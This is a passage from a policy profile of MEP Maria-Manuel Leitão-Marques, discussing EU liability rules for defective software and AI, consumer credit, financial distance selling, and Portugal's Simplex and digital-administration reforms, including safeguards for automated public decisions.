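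The directive covers the wrist and the wall. It doesn't cover the car, because it excludes damage that a defective component does to the product containing it, so the driver would have to rely on the sales contract or insurance. (Leitão-Marques signed one amendment that deleted this exclusion and another that kept it.) The claim would then go roughly like this:

1. The driver proves the damage with medical records and repair bills.
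2. The driver asks the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, such as the car's logs. This takes enough facts to make the claim plausible. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the software was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of accident, or if the malfunction was obvious, for example because the car accelerated when it should have stopped.
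4. Once there is a defect, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
5. If the driver still faces excessive difficulty because the technology is so complex, it is enough to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. Similar accidents after the same software update might be sufficient.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with logs showing that the driver pressed the accelerator. It can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if an update under its control caused the defect.

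In October 2023, Leitão-Marques said consumers had to prove that "the possibility of a defect existed" and that the software caused damage. The final law is stricter because they must show that a defect was likely, not just possible.

A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because a system that learns may behave in ways its maker could not have foreseen. Amendments 400 and 401 would have abolished the defence, but the directive keeps it and lets member states make exceptions.

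### What the AI liability proposal would have added

If software instead rejects someone's job application because it was trained on biased data, the applicant has no injury, damaged property or lost data to claim for, and the new directive doesn't allow claims for discrimination or purely financial loss.

The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 with such cases in mind. It was still under examination when the Parliament adopted the product liability rules, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Better protection for consumers against damages by defective products* described it as a further source of protection. The directive would have left the right to compensation to national law, so people would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have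 presumed that a company's breach of a relevant duty of care caused what the AI system did. The job applicant could have used these rules against the employer as well as the developer.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Opponents had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough, and that a third set of rules would add cost and uncertainty. The applicant now depends on national liability law and on the rules against discrimination and misuse of personal data. These can lead to compensation, but how much help the applicant gets with evidence depends on the country and the type of claim.

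Amendment 109, which Leitão-Marques co-signed in May 2023, would have closed part of this gap. It would have let people claim for non-material damage alone, and its examples included reputational harm caused by biased data in recruitment software. The claim would have been against the software's makers or suppliers, and the employer using it would have remained outside the directive. However, reputational harm is hard to value, which makes it hard to insure when liability doesn't depend on fault.

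How far product liability covers chatbots is also uncertain. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* examines this question. A chatbot is software, but the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot that gives bad medical advice is more like the newspaper or the parking software.

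### Consumer credit

The consumer credit file was the closest to her academic work on household debt. The 2008 directive did not apply to loans below €200, and much "buy now, pay later" credit fell outside it. A shopper could take on several small debts at the checkout without any lender checking whether they could repay them all. Lenders had also begun to use automated systems and new kinds of personal data to decide who got credit and at what price.

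Leitão-Marques was the S&D's shadow rapporteur. After the committee vote in July 2022, she said that "what tastes and smells like credit" should be regulated as credit, according to the S&D Group's *S&Ds*. She accused right-wing colleagues of underestimating the human tragedy that unregulated lending can cause. Speaking for herself as well as the group, she said that the duty to check whether a borrower can repay was "particularly important to me" because it prevents people from becoming permanent debtors.

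The opposing argument concerned cost and competition. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, who negotiated for Renew Europe, wanted to protect consumers while "supporting the competitiveness of legitimate credit providers", according to IEU Monitoring (2022). A full credit check on a €60 purchase could cost the lender more than the loan earns. The directive partly addresses this by making the check proportionate to the nature, length, value and risk of the loan. In the S&D Group's *New credit market law will better protect consumers, thanks to S&Ds*, Leitão-Marques counted this among the S&D's achievements and said that the EPP had pressed hard to leave out small loans and "buy now, pay later".

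The Parliament adopted the directive in September 2023 by 608 votes to 8, with 15 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023). Leitão-Marques spoke in the debate the day before. The rules have applied since 20 November 2026. They cover most credit up to €100,000 but exempt some short, interest-free payment delays that a shop offers without an outside lender. A lender may not grant credit if the check shows that the borrower is unlikely to repay. In *Consumers to get extra protection when taking out a loan* (2023), the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed this restriction and the duty on governments to prevent excessive costs.

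Lenders may not use data from social networks or sensitive data, such as health information, to judge whether someone can repay. If the assessment is automated, the borrower can ask for an explanation and a human review. Parltrack's *119 Amendments of Marc TARABELLA related to 2021/0171(COD)* shows that the Commission's original text allowed lenders to vary their prices according to a profile of the consumer's behaviour. The final law still permits this, but lenders must tell consumers when automated processing has set the price.

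### Financial services sold at a distance

Someone who buys insurance or a pension online may deal only with a chatbot and a series of forms, which can make the product hard to understand and even harder to cancel. The 2002 rules on distance selling of financial services date from a time when people used the telephone and post. Leitão-Marques negotiated the replacement rules on behalf of the S&D, but Parltrack lists no plenary speech by her on the file, and her contribution to the result is hard to identify.

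Directive (EU) 2023/2673 has applied since June 2026. A company that uses a chatbot or automated adviser to explain a financial service must let the customer speak to a person before signing the contract. Websites must have a clearly visible function for withdrawing from a contract during the withdrawal period, usually 14 days. This rule also covers ordinary online purchases. The directive also restricts page designs that push customers towards a choice. Human contact is probably the most expensive requirement for companies, since automation saves money mainly by reducing the need for staff.

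### Political advertising and virtual worlds

Leitão-Marques spoke in both plenary debates on political advertising, in February 2023 and February 2024. Regulation (EU) 2024/900 requires political advertisements to carry a label identifying who paid for them. Online advertisers may target people only with data that those people provided and explicitly agreed to share for this purpose, and they may not build profiles from sensitive data. She had supported a similar opt-in for behavioural data and political advertising in the DSA. Google and Meta objected that the rules were unworkable and stopped carrying political advertising in the EU before the regulation took full effect in October 2025. Their withdrawal ended targeting on those services but also deprived small parties of a cheap way to reach voters.

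The report on virtual worlds, by the Spanish EPP member Pablo Arias Echeverría, was a non-binding resolution on cyberviolence and risks to mental health, personal data and consumers. Leitão-Marques wanted the Commission to assess how far existing legislation covered virtual worlds, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs are fine tuning their report on virtual worlds*. This was cautious for someone who had co-signed so many new duties for platforms, but the DSA did not yet apply in full. IMCO adopted the report in November 2023 by 31 votes to 2, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs request European Commission consider legislative proposal on virtual worlds*.

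## Digital technology in public administration

Leitão-Marques had more control over digital policy in the Portuguese government than in the European Parliament. In Portugal she was in charge of Simplex, a programme to make dealing with the state quicker and cheaper. As an MEP she returned to the subject on two smaller files, one about how the EU's institutions treat citizens and one about how public bodies exchange data across borders.

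### How Simplex worked

Portugal's first general attempt at simplification, a 1999 decree, required public offices to write plainly and stay open over lunch, among other things, but it left most procedures in place. Simplex aimed to remove or merge the procedures themselves. Silveira, Freitas and colleagues recount in *The Simplification of Procedures in Portuguese Administrative Law* (2022) that the prime minister presented ten measures to parliament in January 2006, and that a full programme of 333 followed in March. One of the ten cut the time for registering a trademark to an hour. Another replaced four filings of company accounts with a single online one.

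When the programme returned in 2016 as Simplex+, a team toured the country collecting ideas at open meetings. Over three years, 2,634 citizens and businesspeople contributed, along with 283 civil servants at separate sessions. The Administrative Modernisation Agency (AMA) also received 802 written proposals, according to the OECD's *SIMPLEX*, a case description that came from the programme itself. Start-ups entered 196 projects in a competition, and the three winners joined the 255 measures of the 2016 edition.

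The government published the measures online with their deadlines and the public bodies responsible for them. Representatives of all the ministries reviewed progress every two weeks. The body responsible for a measure also had to budget for it, so Leitão-Marques probably relied heavily on publicity and the prime minister's backing to get other ministries to act. (For the 2018 edition, the publicity included television videos with a famous magician.)

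### Companies, houses and certificates

Before 2005, founding a company in Portugal took a deed signed before a notary, an entry in the commercial register and separate registration with the tax authority and other services. Empresa na Hora ("On the Spot Firm") reduced this to one visit:

1. The founders go to a commercial registration office.
2. An official sets up and registers the company there, without a notary's deed.
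3. The office informs the tax authority and the other services itself.

The time needed to start a business fell from weeks or months to under an hour, according to the OECD's *Making Life Easy for Citizens and Businesses in Portugal*. An online version of the service followed in 2006. The World Bank named Portugal the top reformer for starting a business in its *Doing Business* report for 2007.

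In the European Parliament, Leitão-Marques was shadow rapporteur on a directive about digital tools in company law. Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2023/0089(COD)* lists an amendment under her name that called for an administrative or judicial check in every member state, possibly involving notaries and lawyers, so that company data would be reliable across borders. The amendment is compatible with Empresa na Hora, which dropped the notary but kept the registration official.

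Casa Pronta ("House Ready") applies the same idea to buying a home. At one counter, the buyer pays the transaction tax and signs the contract with the seller. The registration officer then records the new owner, cancels the seller's mortgage and registers the buyer's.

Asking people for the same information only once is harder, because offices must be able to read one another's records. Applicants for public contracts, for example, used to bring certificates showing that they owed no tax or social security contributions. Under one of the first ten Simplex measures, the office checks this electronically. A 2008 law then barred registration offices from asking for information already in their own files. Since 2014, no public service may ask for information the administration already has if the person authorises access to it. Leitão-Marques was out of government when this general rule was introduced,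 but she and her colleagues had built some of what it depends on, including the Citizen Card, which combined people's identity, tax, social security and health numbers.

### Results

In her CV, Leitão Marques counts more than 850 completed initiatives in central government between 2005 and 2011 and more than 330 in local government, on average over 80% of those planned. These figures show that ministries did much of what they had promised, but they give a minor change to a form the same weight as Empresa na Hora.

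The later completion figures are also hard to interpret. As minister, she put the execution rate of the 2016 edition at 62%, which included measures "in the concluding phase", according to ECO News' *Simplex+ 2016 had an execution rate of 62%*. By April 2019 that edition's rate had risen to 89%. The 2018 edition was already at 83%, even though 154 of its measures were not due until the end of 2019 and another 15 until the end of 2020. Its rate therefore probably included measures that were on schedule but unfinished.

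Nova University estimated the savings from 13 of the 255 measures in the 2016 edition. It used a version of the Standard Cost Model, which multiplies the time a task takes by the cost of that time and by how often people do the task. The OECD entry gives these results:

- about €624 million in potential savings on administrative costs;
- about €1.1 billion in added value for the economy;
- 490,000 hours of work saved in public administration, roughly a year's work for 300 full-time staff.

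These are large numbers for 13 measures, but the measures make up only 5% of the edition and may have been the most valuable, so the numbers can't be scaled up to the rest. The model also estimates what people are expected to save, and actual savings may be smaller if, for instance, a new online form is confusing. In her first period in government, Leitão-Marques supported a pilot study of user satisfaction with public services, which could have revealed such problems.

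Outside assessments of Simplex were favourable but gave little information about its measurable effects. The OECD called the early programmes unique among its member countries. Silveira and colleagues described Simplex as the first robust simplification policy to cover all areas of government. They were more doubtful about the code of administrative procedure that Portugal adopted in 2015, while Leitão-Marques was out of office, and found it unclear whether the code had sped up decisions.

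### Experiments and automation

On 12 October 2016 Leitão-Marques presented LabX, a laboratory for public services to try out new ideas. She said that testing proposals in a controlled environment would "limit the risk and cost of failure", according to LabX's *Making the future today* (2019). The argument is strongest for services that a whole country uses, where a bad design is expensive to reverse. The laboratory had a budget of €1 million, of which the European Social Fund paid €569,500, according to AMA's *Laboratório de Experimentação da Administrativa Pública*.

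LabX staff first study how people use a service, then design changes with them and test the result. LabX's *Promover a experimentação na Administração Pública* describes one project on face-to-face service at the citizen shops, where several public bodies have counters under one roof. The laboratory has outlasted the government that created it, and in May 2026 it was still operating as a team in the state's agency for technological reform (LabX, 2026).

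Her clearest statement on the use of data as minister was about the automatic income tax returns Portugal introduced in 2017. She said they represented "a future towards which the state is moving", ECO News reported. Tax returns suit automation because the rules are fixed and the state already holds most of the data. Her documented remarks from those years are about automation and experiments of this kind. She described AI projects in Portuguese public services only later, in her 2023 speech on the AI Act.

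### Rules for the EU's own administration

The EU has no general law on how its institutions must handle a citizen's case. The Parliament asked the Commission to propose one in 2013 and 2016, without success. It asked again in 2023, adding recommendations on digital services and automated decisions. Karen Melchior, a Danish member of Renew Europe, was the rapporteur, and Leitão-Marques was the S&D's shadow rapporteur, according to Parltrack. Leitão-Marques voted for the report in the legal affairs committee, which adopted it by 24 votes to 0. The plenary adopted it on 22 November 2023 by 531 votes to 17, with 66 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Digitalisation and Administrative Law* (2023). Like the AI resolutions, it was not binding.

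Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/2161(INL)* lists 21 amendments under her name, many of which resemble her work in Lisbon. They called for pilot projects to test innovations safely, ways for users to give feedback, and services that can exchange data. Another cited AI that answers citizens' questions as an example of how technology can make information more accessible. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Digitalisation and Administrative Law* (2023) includes all of these ideas, several almost word for word.

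### An automated refusal

Suppose a mother applies online for child benefit. The program checks the population register, finds the child listed at a different address because nobody updated the entry after a move, and refuses the claim. The resolution concerns only the EU's institutions, so it would not cover this case, but the safeguards it describes would be relevant in much the same way.

The mother first needs to know about the refusal and how the program reached it. The committee wanted the administration to be open about the criteria for automated decisions that affect citizens. But a clear notice only helps if she sees it in time. In Portugal, an electronic notification used to take effect after 25 working days if the recipient had not opened the account. A 2021 amendment cut this to five, according to Silveira and colleagues. This speeds up the procedure, but someone who rarely goes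 online could lose part of the appeal period before learning of the decision.

She also needs to know the reasons for the decision. The committee called for a right to a personal explanation of both the algorithm's output and how the administration used it. If told only "conditions not met", she would not know that the register lists the child elsewhere and needs correcting. The committee also called for a right to have errors corrected and a "right to err", which would let people fix their own mistakes without a penalty.

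The resolution is least clear on human review. The committee wanted humans to oversee machine learning, and in a recital it limited machine learning in the EU administration to handling data, such as reading scanned documents. Under that limit, a machine-learning system could not refuse a claim, though a program with fixed rules still could. But human oversight of a system doesn't necessarily give the mother a right to have an official decide her case again.

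To appeal, she would need to put her case to someone who could overturn the refusal. Melchior proposed that digital systems should respect the right to be represented and heard, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Karen MELCHIOR related to 2021/2161(INL)*. Heidi Hautala, a Finnish Green, warned in an amendment that automated systems could cause problems for legal review, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Heidi HAUTALA related to 2021/2161(INL)*. The resolution adopted both points but did not set out a separate appeal procedure for automated decisions.

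Leitão-Marques voted for all of these safeguards. None of her amendments with a published text deals with notice, reasons, human review or appeal. Parltrack gives no text for amendment 60, but its position in the numbering suggests that it was about sharing good practice. An MEP has no need to amend a passage she already agrees with, so the apparent lack of amendments on these safeguards doesn't mean that she thought them unimportant. She had also co-signed amendments on explanations, human correction and complaints in other AI files.

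She did work on one safeguard, access to a person. The draft already provided for a human contact point, and her amendment 67 specified that people should be able to reach it in person as well as remotely. In the example, an official at a counter might notice the old address within minutes. But the mother would still need that official to have the authority to reopen the case, and the amendment did not mention such authority.

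### Exchanging data across borders

The Interoperable Europe Act is meant to help public bodies in different EU countries use one another's data. For a Latvian office to accept a Portuguese birth record electronically, the two computer systems have to connect, and the entries have to mean the same thing in both. The offices also have to agree on who answers requests, and the law has to allow the exchange. The act requires public bodies to assess how certain planned changes would affect such exchanges and encourages them to share software.

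Leitão-Marques had a small role as the S&D's shadow rapporteur for IMCO's opinion, according to Parltrack. Francisco Guerreiro, a Portuguese member of the Green group, drafted the opinion. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection* (2023) called for "equal and easy access" to public services for older people, people with disabilities and those with limited access to digital services. It also sought to avoid repeat assessments and excessive burdens on small local authorities.

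These aims fit her other work, but the opinion doesn't show which ones she pressed for. Its wording on repeat assessments and cybersecurity closely matches amendments by another S&D member, listed in Parltrack's *43 Amendments of Adriana MALDONADO LÓPEZ related to 2022/0379(COD)*. The Parliament adopted the act in February 2024 by 524 votes to 18, with 97 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Measures for a high level of public sector interoperability across the Union* (2024). Most of it has applied since July 2024.

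### Simpler procedures and the people they can harm

Digital procedures save the most when everyone uses them, which gives governments a reason to close counters. People who can't use a website then have to rely on relatives or pay someone to help. Leitão-Marques has fairly consistently combined digital services with in-person help. Empresa na Hora and Casa Pronta both began as counters, with technology connecting the offices behind them. In her amendments to the administrative law resolution, she asked for offline as well as online help and for attention to people with few digital skills. Keeping both channels costs money, though, and the savings estimates for Simplex don't show how much of the gain a government would have to spend on counter staff.

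Errors in the data are a harder problem, because asking people for information only once can make the errors worse. Someone who has to bring a certificate can read it first. When offices exchange the data directly, the person may not see a mistake until it has led to a refusal. The mistake may also reach several services and, under the Interoperable Europe Act, could reach other countries. It would help to show applicants the data before the decision and to pass any correction on to every office that used it.

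A government could also let software approve straightforward claims but leave refusals to an official. Most applicants would still get a quick answer, and nobody would lose a benefit because of an address that no person had checked. But officials under time pressure may confirm whatever the program suggests. Wrong approvals can also do harm, since the state may later ask families to repay money they have already spent.
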